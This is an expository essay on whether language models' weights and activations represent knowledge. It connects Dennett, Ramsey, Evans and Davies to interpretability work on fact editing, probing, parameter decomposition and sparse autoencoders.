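Jesseba Fernando and Grigori Guitchounts took the first approach in 2025. They followed a language model's list of activations for a token through the layers. Single activations changed fairly continuously from layer to layer. When the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, the list followed a curved trajectory that behaved in the earlier layers as if an attractor were nearby. The comparison to an attractor is loose because a transformer's rule of change differs at every layer, so there is no single law whose fixed points one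 could look for. The trajectory also ends after the last layer, whether or not it has settled.

Some models come closer to having a single law. Jonas Geiping and colleagues (2025) trained a language model that passes its activations through the same block of layers many times before it produces a token. For many tokens the state settled towards a fixed point, but for some, including numerals in arithmetic questions, it orbited. Mozes Jacobs and colleagues (2025) found that vision transformers not designed to be recurrent can behave similarly. They closely imitated a trained model with a network that had only two distinct blocks, each applied repeatedly, and recovered 96% of the original's accuracy on a standard image classification test. In the models they studied, states for images of the same class converged in direction as they passed through the layers, and small disturbances tended to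 correct themselves.

This last result bears on the usual practice of describing a layer by its active features. Even if such a description is accurate for every layer, a researcher may not be able to predict from it whether a small change at one layer will fade or grow before it reaches the output. A researcher who knows that states for dogs converge can predict that a small change will fade, and that one large enough to move the state into the region for cats will alter the answer.

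Zhilin Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models paraphrase a sentence, then paraphrase the paraphrase, and so on. The sentences often fell into a cycle in which the model alternated between two wordings, and the cycle persisted when the researchers made the model's choice of words more random or switched between models. The state in this system is the text itself, so the result is not direct evidence about representations inside the model. But it does show that repeatedly applying a model can produce attractors that would be hard to predict from any single paraphrase, even with a complete list of what the model encoded while producing it.

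## Storage and editing experiments: whether weights hold knowledge or only dispositions

A language model that answers "Paris" when asked where the Eiffel Tower is will give the same answer tomorrow, although today's activations will be gone. Whatever it has learned about the tower must be in its weights. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, therefore distinguishes the content stored in a network's weights from the content of its activations. A sceptic can agree that training changed the weights but deny that they have any content. On this view, training only disposed the model to answer "Paris", much as loading a die disposes it to land on six.

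### Explicit, implicit and tacit representation

In 1983 Daniel Dennett distinguished explicit, implicit and tacit representation. A system represents a fact explicitly if it contains a separate structure, such as a stored sentence, that expresses the fact and that some part of the system can read. It implicitly represents whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. A program that stores "Paris is the capital of France" and "France is in Europe" implicitly represents that Paris is the capital of a European country, even before it derives this. A system represents a fact tacitly if its construction makes it behave as if it had the information, without needing a structure that expresses the fact. Dennett's example was a pocket calculator, whose circuits add 2 and 3 to get 5 without looking up a statement that 2 + 3 = 5.

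In an older example of Dennett's, a programmer complained that a rival's chess program thought it should get its queen out early. The remark was useful because an opponent could expect to spend the game chasing that queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations of pieces and moves, but none that meant anything like "get the queen out early".

Such a habit might arise if the program gave a position one point for every square its pieces could reach. The queen can usually reach more squares than any other piece, so early queen moves would score well. A programmer who wanted to remove the habit would find no line about the queen to delete. She would have to change the scoring, which would also change how the program uses its rooks and bishops.

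Robert Cummins described further cases in 1986. A program that looks for faults in a circuit might test the capacitors only after it has checked the wiring. The fact that it has reached the capacitor test then carries the information that the wiring is sound, though no data structure records this. Directions such as "second left, then right" can get a visitor to a house without describing where the house is, because the layout of the streets supplies the remaining information.

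### Ramsey's case against tacit representation

Connectionists have often said that a trained network's weights, taken as a whole, represent what it has learned, as a kind of know-how. Ramsey (2007), in *Tacit representation and its problems*, chapter 5 of his book, replies that this confuses representing something with being disposed to do something. A network that can distinguish mines from rocks has weights that produce the right output for each sonar echo. Ramsey thinks this explains the network's skill and sees no reason to add that the weights stand for anything. Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez (2009), in *Where is Cognitive Science Heading?*, quote his verdict that such states are "nothing other than straightforward, non representational dispositional states".

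The argument works well against the chess program's supposed belief about its queen. It is less decisive about weights in general, because explicit representations also give a system dispositions. A program with "Paris is the capital of France" in its memory is disposed to answer "Paris". So showing that a network's weights give it a disposition doesn't show that they do nothing more. We also need to know what inside the network produces the disposition, and whether we can separate the cause of one answer from the causes of the others.

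Calvo Garzón and García Rodríguez instead reply that Ramsey looks too closely at single units and ignores the connections between them. Training arranges a network's hidden activations so that distances between them reflect relations in the world. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton trained a network on family trees, and it could then infer relationships it had not been given. They argue that if the hidden layer reproduces the structure of the family, it is a map-like representation by Ramsey's own standard. Ramsey had objected that clusters in the activations show nothing unless one already assumes that the units represent. They answer that the relations between the activation patterns matter, rather than what each unit responds to.

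This reply also depends on the network using those relations, as Gładziejewski's conditions require. Mallory argues that attention in a transformer does use them, because it computes with the relations between lists of activations. The weights determine which relations among activations can affect the output, so they matter even to someone who looks for content only in activations.

### A network with sixteen propositions

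Ramsey had earlier drawn a more radical conclusion. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that if networks that spread what they learn over all their weights are correct models of human memory, then people have no beliefs. They did not try to show that the models were correct, and they expected some critics of connectionism to welcome the argument as a reason to reject the models.

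Ramsey and colleagues started from what we ordinarily assume about beliefs. We assume that a person can lose one belief and keep the rest, as when Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. We also assume that a person can reach a conclusion from one belief without using another that would have supported it. In their example, a butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed and that the train no longer runs. He could infer from either belief that the butler is lying, and we assume there is a fact about which one he used. Ramsey and colleagues call these assumptions propositional modularity, the view that beliefs are separate states with content and that each can have its own effects.

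Most earlier models of memory satisfied these assumptions. In a semantic network, for example, each proposition has its own node, with labeled links to the concepts it involves. Deleting the node for "the policeman arrested the hippie" leaves every other proposition in place.

Their network had no such nodes. It had sixteen input units, four hidden units and one output unit. The input coded a subject, such as "dogs", and a predicate, such as "have fur". An output near 1 meant "true" and one near 0 meant "false". After training on sixteen propositions, the network classified all of them correctly. It also correctly classified two propositions that were not in the training set, "cats have legs" as true and "cats have scales" as false. A second network, trained on the same propositions and one more, had different weights throughout.

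They could not identify any part of the first network with "dogs have fur", since every proposition depended on the same small set of weights. They argued that it therefore made no sense to ask which proposition had caused a given answer. The two networks also seemed to share no feature that a psychologist could use to classify both as believing that dogs have fur. Beliefs would then be like caloric, a fluid that physicists once identified with heat but that had no counterpart in the theory of moving molecules. They admitted that it is a judgment call whether a new theory differs enough from an old one to justify this conclusion.

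The step from shared weights to the absence of separate states is too quick. Consider a memory with two weights and one output, which looks up each fact by a key, meaning a particular pattern of input. The key for fact A is (0.6, 0.8) and the key for fact B is (0.8, −0.6). With weights of 1.4 and 0.2, both keys give an output of 1:

0.6 × 1.4 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 1

0.8 × 1.4 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 1

Each fact depends on both weights. But if we change the weights to 0.8 and −0.6, the output for A falls to 0 while the output for B stays at 1. We have removed one fact and kept the other, even though we changed both weights.

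This works because the two keys are at right angles. If they overlapped, any change to A would also partly change B. Only four patterns can be at right angles to one another in a layer of four hidden units, so the patterns for sixteen propositions would have to overlap. Ramsey and colleagues may therefore have been right about their own network. Their comparison of two networks is weaker evidence, because networks that start from different random weights usually end with different weights even when they learn the same thing.

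### Evans's language of a hundred sentences

An experimenter can test whether facts have separate causes, as the philosopher Gareth Evans showed in 1981 with a very small imaginary language. It has ten names and ten predicates, and each sentence combines one of each, so there are 100 sentences. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, compares two theories of what the sentences mean. One has 100 axioms, each giving the meaning of a whole sentence. The other has 21. Ten specify what the names refer to, ten specify what the predicates are true of, and the last makes a sentence true if its predicate is true of the thing named.

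Both theories give the same meaning for every sentence, so a speaker who understands all 100 fits both. Evans thought that one theory could still be a better description of the speaker. By a disposition he meant an underlying state that causes the behaviour, and the two theories imply different numbers of such states. According to the first, the speaker has 100 states, one per sentence. According to the second, each name and each predicate has its own state, and understanding any sentence involves two of them. The theories then predict different things about loss and learning:

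| Event | 100 separate states | 20 shared states |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker loses one state | 1 sentence goes | 10 sentences go |
| The speaker loses two states, in the second case those for one name and one predicate | 2 sentences go | 19 sentences go |
| The speaker learns ten sentences that between them contain every name and predicate | The speaker understands those 10 | The speaker understands all 100 |

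The small transformer that learned to add modulo 113 is a real example of the evidence about learning. Nanda and colleagues trained it on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. Early in training it got those sums right and the others wrong, as a speaker with a separate state for each sentence would. Much later, it also became accurate on sums outside its training set.

Evans called his speaker's states tacit knowledge but didn't consider them beliefs. He compared them to the state of a rat that avoids a food which once made it sick. A person who believes that a food is poisonous can use this belief to protect her family, murder a rival or build up a tolerance with small doses, while the rat's state only leads it to avoid the food. Similarly, a speaker's state for a name is used only to understand sentences that contain the name.

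Wright noticed that Evans speaks of 20 states although the theory has 21 axioms. Evans defines the state for a name partly by how it combines with the states for predicates, so a state for the last axiom would have nothing to do. Wright takes this as a sign that Evans hasn't explained what it is for a speaker's states to correspond to the axioms, since no sentence's meaning can be derived without the last one. A defender of Evans could reply that something in the speaker must still combine names with predicates, and that if it were damaged, the speaker would lose all 100 sentences at once.

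Wright's more serious objection is that we could keep the list of 100 meanings and add claims about causes, for example that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing a certain name. This would predict the same losses without any axiom about what the name refers to. Ramsey could make a similar objection, since a gun's firing pin is a shared cause of every shot the gun fires but doesn't represent anything. Evans's tests can therefore distinguish one arrangement of causes from another, but they don't show that any of the causes has content.

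Wright prefers to think of a speaker as embodying a program, as a homing pigeon might embody a procedure for finding its way home. The parts of the program need not correspond one to one with brain states. This proposal suits networks that spread their processing over many units, but Wright admits that someone still has to explain what it means for a system to embody information.

### Davies and Budding on tacit knowledge in networks

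The philosopher Martin Davies turned Evans's idea into a general definition. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) sets out the three conditions Davies proposed in 1990. First, we can describe the system's inputs and outputs in terms of what they mean. Second, the system is causally systematic, which means that when several input-output transitions follow a common pattern in meaning, a single mechanism is responsible for all of them. Third, the inputs that follow the pattern share some physical property that engages the mechanism.

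Budding illustrates the second condition with a network that completes sentences about tourist attractions in Paris and Berlin. If the network is causally systematic, one internal factor is involved in completing every sentence about the Eiffel Tower, whatever the wording. Altering that factor should change all of those answers without affecting answers about the Brandenburg Gate. A network that had memorised each sentence separately could behave identically until someone intervened, but altering whatever produces one of its answers should change only that answer.

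Davies doubted that networks with distributed activations could meet the third condition. The pattern for "coffee" in "drinking coffee" differs from the pattern in "a cup of coffee", so they may share no property that could engage a common mechanism. Budding replies that the patterns only have to be close together, and that transformers place words with similar meanings near each other. A transformer starts with the same activations for the token "coffee" in both phrases, apart from any information about position, and these diverge only once attention mixes in other words. Repeated words therefore meet Davies's stricter condition at the input. Budding needs the weaker condition for paraphrases that use different words, but closeness doesn't guarantee that the same mechanism is at work. She accepts that experiments have to show that it is.

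An older view gives reason to expect less from those experiments. *Connectionism, competence, and explanation* (1990) describes a standard connectionist position, due to Paul Smolensky. On this position, a theory such as Evans's list of axioms describes an idealised part of a network's behaviour but doesn't explain it, because the network doesn't know the axioms, even tacitly. The article contrasts this with a "rogue" model that contains two systems, or two aspects of a single system, only one of which knows the axioms.

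Budding claims less than the word "knowledge" suggests. She sets aside whether tacit knowledge is knowledge in the full sense, and she follows Davies in not requiring that the shared internal factor itself be describable in terms of meaning. Ramsey could therefore accept all her evidence. But Budding expects that an experimenter can find and alter this factor separately, and Ramsey uses "tacit" for cases where no separate state corresponds to each item. He could not call such a factor tacit, so he would have to rely on his argument against receptors and call it a relay.

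### Feed-forward layers as memories

Budding's evidence comes from experiments on a particular part of the transformer. After attention has mixed information between tokens, a feed-forward layer processes each token by itself. If x is the token's list of activations when it reaches the layer, the layer adds

Σᵢ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

to that list. Each hidden unit i has two lists of weights. The first, kᵢ, determines which inputs activate the unit. The second, vᵢ, is what the unit contributes when it is active. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that such layers work as memories, in which the k's are keys and the v's are the values stored under them.

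They tested the idea on a language model with sixteen layers by sampling 160 keys and collecting the pieces of text that activated each one most strongly. People who read these texts found a pattern for every key. In the lower layers it was often a shared final word, such as "press", and in the upper layers it was more often a topic, such as television series. The values in the upper layers favoured the words that tended to come next in those texts.

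These results partly support the view that weights store items, but the items were not single facts. Most keys responded to several different patterns. In about two thirds of cases, the layer's combined prediction also differed from that of every unit in it, so reading the units one by one, like dictionary entries, would usually have given the wrong prediction for the layer.

### Changing one fact

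In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find and rewrite individual facts in a language model. They looked for the facts with a method called causal tracing. They gave the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the activations for "Space Needle", so that the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored the original activations one place at a time and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. Restoring feed-forward layers in the middle of the model, at the last token of the name, had a large effect. They concluded that these layers retrieve facts about the subject.

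Their editing method treats the second set of weights in one of these layers, W, as a memory that gives the value Wk for any key k. To give the key k* a new value v*, it changes the weights to

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*) (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

C records how often different input activations occur together, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. As in our example of the memory with two weights, the formula makes W′k* equal v* exactly. It uses C to change the values of other common keys as little as possible.

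Meng and colleagues tested thousands of false facts, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. After editing, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, almost always gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one, and it did so for about 96% of paraphrases. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, it gave the right answer the higher probability in about 75% of cases, compared with about 78% before editing.

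Budding considers this preliminary evidence for causal systematicity, because one change affected many wordings of a fact without affecting most other facts. The results are also hard to reconcile with the idea that all of a model's facts are like the chess program's habit, which nobody could alter without altering much else. Ramsey and colleagues had inferred from shared weights that a network has no separate beliefs to gain or lose, but here an experimenter changed one fact by adjusting a whole layer.

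But the evidence matches only part of Evans's account. In the language he describes, a state for a name contributes to ten sentences with ten different meanings, whereas each edit in these experiments changed one fact in several wordings. A model with a separate entry for every fact could produce the same results if each entry covered every wording of its fact. To show something like Evans's shared states, an edit would have to carry over to other facts that depend on the one changed.

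### Where a fact is and where an edit works

In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues tested the connection between the two halves of Meng's method, causal tracing and editing. If causal tracing finds the layer that stores a fact, edits to that layer should work better than edits elsewhere. They traced many facts, edited them in different layers and compared the results. The tracing results were almost no help in predicting which layer would be best to edit, and edits often succeeded in layers where tracing had found little effect.

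The transformer's design suggests one explanation. Each layer adds its output to a running total of activations, so a strong enough signal from almost any layer can outweigh the others. A successful edit at one layer therefore doesn't show that the fact was stored there. Budding points to another possibility, that several layers store the same fact, in which case tracing finds only some of them.

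On either explanation, a successful edit shows that changing certain weights is enough to change an answer. It doesn't show that the original answer depended on a state in those weights, which Davies's definition requires. It would be better evidence if removing something also removed a whole family of answers. Budding acknowledged the general difficulty in an interview for Cursor's *ChatGPT knows a lot, but does it have real knowledge?*, saying that one could write an entire dissertation on how to make sure an intervention is truly causal.

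Another problem is that editing methods aren't specific to knowledge. In 2024, Jingcheng Niu and colleagues used the same kind of method to change how language models handled points of grammar. They concluded that feed-forward weights store complex patterns, but that these patterns don't amount to knowledge of facts.

### Whether edits spread to related facts

In 2023 Roi Cohen and colleagues built a test of 5,000 edits to see whether changing one fact in a model also changed the answers that follow from it. For example, a model edited to say that Jack Depp is Johnny Depp's son should also say that Lily-Rose Depp is Jack's sister. The editing methods they tried often failed to change the related answers. Leaving the weights alone and stating the new fact in the prompt worked better overall. In the same year Zexuan Zhong and colleagues found a similar failure with questions that need two or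 more steps. After an edit that replaced the British prime minister, for example, a model could name the new one but often got the name of the prime minister's spouse wrong.

The prompt's success shows that the models could work out many of the consequences, so a general inability to reason can't explain the failures. The edit changed the model's output about the fact but not whatever the model used to answer related questions.

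This result fits Evans's distinction between a belief and the state of the rat. The model could use the edited fact only to answer questions about that fact, in various wordings, but it could use a fact in the prompt for many purposes. The edit itself could also have caused the failures. If the original model stored facts about the prime minister in several places, editing one would leave the others unchanged, and the original knowledge might still have been as flexible as a belief.

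An experiment on ordinary training avoids this problem because it doesn't involve editing. Also in 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often couldn't supply A when asked about B. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent in 79% of the cases tested, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity in only 33%. Part of the gap could come from how often each name appears in text, but they found the same effect with invented people, where they controlled the training text.

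A person who believes that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother can usually use this belief in both directions. These models seemed to have learned to get from his name to hers but not from hers to his, which favours a separate cause for each direction over a shared one. All of these studies used models from 2023 or earlier. A model that writes out intermediate steps before answering can work out some consequences it would otherwise miss, but this improvement wouldn't show that its weights were arranged differently.

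### How much the weights can hold

Some experiments measure how much a model can store in total, without looking for any particular fact. In 2025 John Morris and colleagues trained hundreds of language models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion weights, on random strings of symbols. Random strings contain no patterns, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. The number of bits each model retained rose with the amount of data, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight.

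A string of 64 symbols, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities, contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a million weights could memorise about 5,100 such strings. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier estimated about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight, using models trained on invented biographies.

These figures can sometimes rule out the possibility that a system has memorised a list. Suppose each axiom in Evans's language takes 10 bits. The list of 100 axioms needs 1,000 bits, while the 20 axioms for names and predicates need 200, plus a little for the rule that combines them. A system that understood every sentence but had room for only 500 bits couldn't have memorised the list, so it would have to use some of its states for several sentences.

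A system with more than enough capacity to memorise every answer might still learn a general method, so its capacity alone doesn't show which it has done. The full table for addition modulo 113 contains about 87,000 bits. The transformer that learned it had more than 200,000 weights, which at 3.6 bits each gave it several times the capacity it needed to memorise the table, but it learned a general method.

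Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. When the text contained more information than a model could hold, the model began to memorise less of each example and to do better on text it hadn't seen. This fits the idea that limited capacity pushes a network from memorising separate items towards picking up on their shared causes. But we can't tell from this what the shared causes are, or whether they stand for anything. Bits here measure how well the model predicts its training data, so capacity estimates are equally compatible with calling the weights a store of knowledge or the basis of a very large set of dispositions.

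### Taking the weights apart

Editing starts from a fact that the experimenter has chosen. Parameter decomposition instead tries to find the natural parts of a network's weights without assuming what they do. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced one version in January 2025, and Lucius Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey published a more practical one later that year. It writes each table of weights as a sum of simple pieces,

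W = Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ

where each piece has the same form as the change that Meng's method adds. A second network learns to estimate, for every input, how much each piece matters. The method then reduces the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts and checks that the output stays the same. Training favours decompositions in which each input needs as few pieces as possible.

This comes close to running Evans's damage test automatically. If a piece matters for only one input, it behaves like an axiom for a single sentence. If the network needs a piece for every sentence about a certain subject, it is a shared cause in Davies's sense. If every output needed every piece, the method would find only a network with many dispositions. In small networks with known mechanisms, the method recovered those mechanisms, including in some networks where several of them shared the same units.

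In late 2025 Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs extended the method to small transformers. In GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, they found pieces that corresponded to concepts such as golf and basketball. This is a first step, and a few interpretable pieces don't show that the rest of the weights divide up as neatly. The method also searches for decompositions with few active pieces, so how well the network works without the other pieces is more informative than finding such a decomposition.

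Jack Merullo and colleagues (2025) separated weights by how widely a model relies on them. They measured curvature, which is how sharply the model's average error rises when its weights move in a given direction. The average error rises a lot if many inputs depend on that direction, but hardly at all if only one memorised passage does. When they removed the directions with low curvature, the models recited much less memorised text. The models also became worse at arithmetic and at recalling facts, but they could still reason logically and answer questions about facts in a text they were given.

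Language models therefore seem to be organized internally in more than one way. Recalled facts depend on narrow directions, as we would expect from the failures of editing and from models' failures on reversed questions, while reasoning depends on directions that many tasks share. This resembles the "rogue" model more than Smolensky's standard picture, although the results don't show that the shared directions correspond to the rules of logic.

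Ramsey's objection to tacit representation applies least to a piece like the one for golf, because an experimenter can remove it and see what changes. But the piece is still a fixed set of weights and has an effect only when suitable activations reach it. Whether anything in the model represents golf depends on what those activations carry and what later layers do with the result.

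## Decoding experiments: information that can be read from activations

Since the early years of backpropagation, researchers have studied what information activations carry. In 1987 Terrence Sejnowski and Charles Rosenberg trained a network called NETtalk to read English text aloud. It received seven letters at a time and had to output the pronunciation of the middle one. Its 80 hidden units fed output units that coded features of pronunciation, such as the position of the tongue, and a speech synthesiser turned these into sound.

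To find out what the hidden layer had learned, Sejnowski and Rosenberg listed 79 pairings of a letter with a sound, such as "c" as in "cat". For each pairing, they averaged the hidden activations over all its occurrences, giving a point in 80-dimensional space. They then clustered nearby points. The widest split was between vowels and consonants. No output unit specifically marked a sound as a vowel, although vowels and consonants required largely different features of pronunciation.

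Ramsey accepts that the clusters exist but holds that they show only response profiles, meaning which inputs produce similar patterns of activation. A thermometer's readings also cluster into summer and winter ones, but nobody concludes that it represents the seasons. NETtalk's defenders could answer that its outputs depended entirely on the hidden layer, which is true of the layer as a whole. But the cluster analysis examined only how inputs affected the hidden units, not which differences between the hidden patterns mattered to the output units.

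### Training and scoring a probe

Cluster analysis finds whatever groups are there, whereas a probe tests for a property that the researcher has chosen. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to predict the part of speech of each word in a sentence from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model of the time. Their simplest probe computes

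p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the list of activations for a word. The table of weights A and the constants b give each of 45 possible tags a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b to make the correct tags more probable, and leaves the language model alone. The probe's score is its accuracy on sentences that it did not see in training. This one reached 97.2%.

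A high score might reflect what the probe has learned rather than what ELMo encodes. To check this, Hewitt and Liang invented control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might count as an adverb wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed at a control task only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

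| Probe | Part of speech (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over twenty points on the random one, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes individual words easier to recognise, which gives the probe a useful shortcut to their parts of speech.

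Another of their baselines kept ELMo's learned vectors for single words but replaced the recurrent layers above them with untrained ones. The linear probe still reached 96.3%, so nearly all of its success on ELMo was possible without anything the recurrent layers had learned. The gap was wider on a harder task, identifying which other word each word depends on grammatically. A comparable probe scored 79.9% on the untrained layers and 89.7% on ELMo's first layer.

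*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks hardly resemble language, because the best model for one is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that worked by giving a language model a prompt scored 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real one. Judged by this gap, called selectivity, it would have been the worst probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested that it was the best. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead to measure how many bits it takes to communicate the labels to someone who already has the activations. The labels take fewer bits when they follow from the activations by a simple rule than when the probe has to memorise them.

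Researchers still use control tasks, and have adapted them to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a state from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when patched in elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state comes. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

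*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, treats high selectivity as showing that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Even if that is right, the experimenter added the probe, and the network itself might contain nothing that reads the same information.

### Information that the task does not need

*Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested whether probes recover only the properties a task requires. It trained models on versions of a task that did or did not require a certain linguistic property, such as verb tense or whether the subject was singular. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases, even when the models learned their word vectors from scratch and so had not inherited the information from earlier training on another task.

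A network can carry information in a unit it doesn't use, as a small example shows. Networks A and B each receive two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and have to output their sum. Both networks have two hidden units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs.

| | First hidden unit | Second hidden unit | Output weights | Hidden activations for inputs 3 and 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x₁ | x₂ | 1 and 1 | 3 and 2 | 5 |
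| Network B | x₁ + x₂ | x₂ | 1 and 0 | 5 and 2 | 5 |

A linear probe can recover x₂ perfectly from either network by reading the second unit. If we set that unit to zero, A's output falls to 3 while B's stays at 5. B's output depends on x₂ only through the first unit, where x₂ is merged with x₁. A researcher who had only the probe's scores would conclude that the second unit did the same job in both networks, though it has no effect on B's output.

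We can also turn A into B gradually. Let the first unit compute x₁ + t·x₂, and let the second unit's output weight be 1 − t. The output is then

x₁ + t·x₂ + (1 − t)·x₂ = x₁ + x₂

for every value of t. As t rises from 0 to 1, the second unit's contribution shrinks to nothing, and the probe's accuracy stays perfect throughout.

### The same function with a different geometry

This is a simple case of a general result. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied linear networks with one hidden layer. If W₁ is the table of weights into that layer and W₂ the table of weights out of it, then for any invertible matrix Q the replacements

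W₁ → QW₁ and W₂ → W₂Q⁻¹

leave the output unchanged, because Q and its inverse cancel. For our two networks, Q has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1).

The transformation can change which inputs produce similar hidden patterns. In A, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden patterns (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are at right angles. In B, they produce (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Neuroscientists often compare brains with models by tabulating such similarities, a method called representational similarity analysis. This method would show a difference between A and B, even though both compute the same function.

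Braun and colleagues derived the complete set of weights that solve a task equally well in such networks. Many of these solutions allow the hidden activations to have almost any geometry. In one example, the hidden activations for a set of items formed the shape of an elephant while the network still placed every item correctly in a hierarchy. In a nonlinear network that classified handwritten digits, they rearranged the hidden activations for 1,024 images into a picture of two elephants without changing any predicted label on the training set. They also point out that one can add hidden units with any incoming weights, as long as their outgoing weights are zero. B's second unit is effectively one of these.

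This weakens an argument that treats NETtalk's clusters as evidence of map-like representation. A match between hidden patterns and the categories of speech sounds is not enough to establish such representation, since another network could pronounce the same words without that match. NETtalk's own pronunciation may still have depended on the match. Similarly, the shape of the groove in Ramsey's toy car guides that car, even though another car could get through the same track by touching the walls.

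The geometry of activations can also mislead when a network does use the information. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) discusses a network trained to report two independent properties of its input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). The network learned both perfectly, and its last layer read both from the same hidden layer. Yet the easy property accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer's activations, and the hard one for only about 5%.

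Suppose that one unit is at 3 or −3 depending on the easy property and another is at 1 or −1 depending on the hard one, with all combinations equally common. The variances are 9 and 1, so the easy property accounts for 90% of the total variance. But the output layer needs only the sign of each unit, which it can read equally reliably from both. A method that finds the directions of greatest variance would rank the easy property far above the hard one, although both outputs matter equally.

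The same bias affects comparisons between networks. A network that had learned both properties looked very similar to one that had learned only the easy property, and very different from one that had learned only the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues trace the imbalance partly to the order of learning, since teaching the hard property first reduced it. It also arises because a network can compute a nonlinear property in several ways that don't translate into one another. Lampinen and colleagues worry about a streetlight effect, in which researchers study the signals that are easiest to find.

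Lampinen and colleagues' extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data without decrypting it. Each intermediate state contains the information the next step needs, in a form designed to prevent anyone from reading it. So if a probe fails to find some information in a system, that is weak evidence that the system lacks it. However, such computation is too slow for many purposes, and they suggest that practical limits like this may lead brains and networks to use formats that are easier to read.

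### Splitting activations into features

Probes find only what researchers think to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find the elements of a network's activations without a list of properties to test. They rest on the superposition hypothesis, that a network can encode more features than it has activations in a layer, provided that only a few are present at a time. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, set out the standard method. A small network, the encoder, converts a list of activations x into a much longer list z, most of whose values are zero. A second set of weights, the decoder, then rebuilds x as a weighted sum of directions:

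x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

(a constant term is left out here). Training adjusts the encoder and the directions to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

where x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the balance.

Suppose that the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and that the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The autoencoder can reconstruct them exactly as 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, or as 2 times the third. The second term of the loss is 2.8λ for the two-feature reconstruction and 2λ for the single-feature one, so training favours the single feature. But if the network's next layer uses the two coordinates separately, the two-feature description is closer to what the network does. Training the autoencoder doesn't take this into account,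 because the loss depends only on the activations.

Researchers then collect the passages that most strongly activate each of the autoencoder's units, and a person or another language model labels what they have in common. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report several limits of the method in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. When researchers replaced some of GPT-4's activations with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million units, its performance fell to that of a model trained with about a tenth of the computing power. The features an autoencoder finds also depend on its training text. Autoencoders trained on ordinary web text generally lacked a good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat transcripts had one.

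### What counts as a feature

Sharkey and colleagues write that a satisfying formal definition of "feature" remains elusive. They call an autoencoder's units "latents" because researchers use "feature" for several different ideas. Nelson Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions in a 2022 study of superposition:

- any function of the input;
- a property of the input that people can understand;
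- a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a single unit to representing.

By the first definition, every hidden unit trivially encodes a feature. The second makes features depend on human understanding, so a network couldn't have one that nobody had a concept for. Elhage and colleagues preferred the third, though they acknowledged it was slightly circular. The third definition uses the word "representing", so it can't help answer Ramsey. It also refers to what some larger network would do rather than to what the network under study does with the property.

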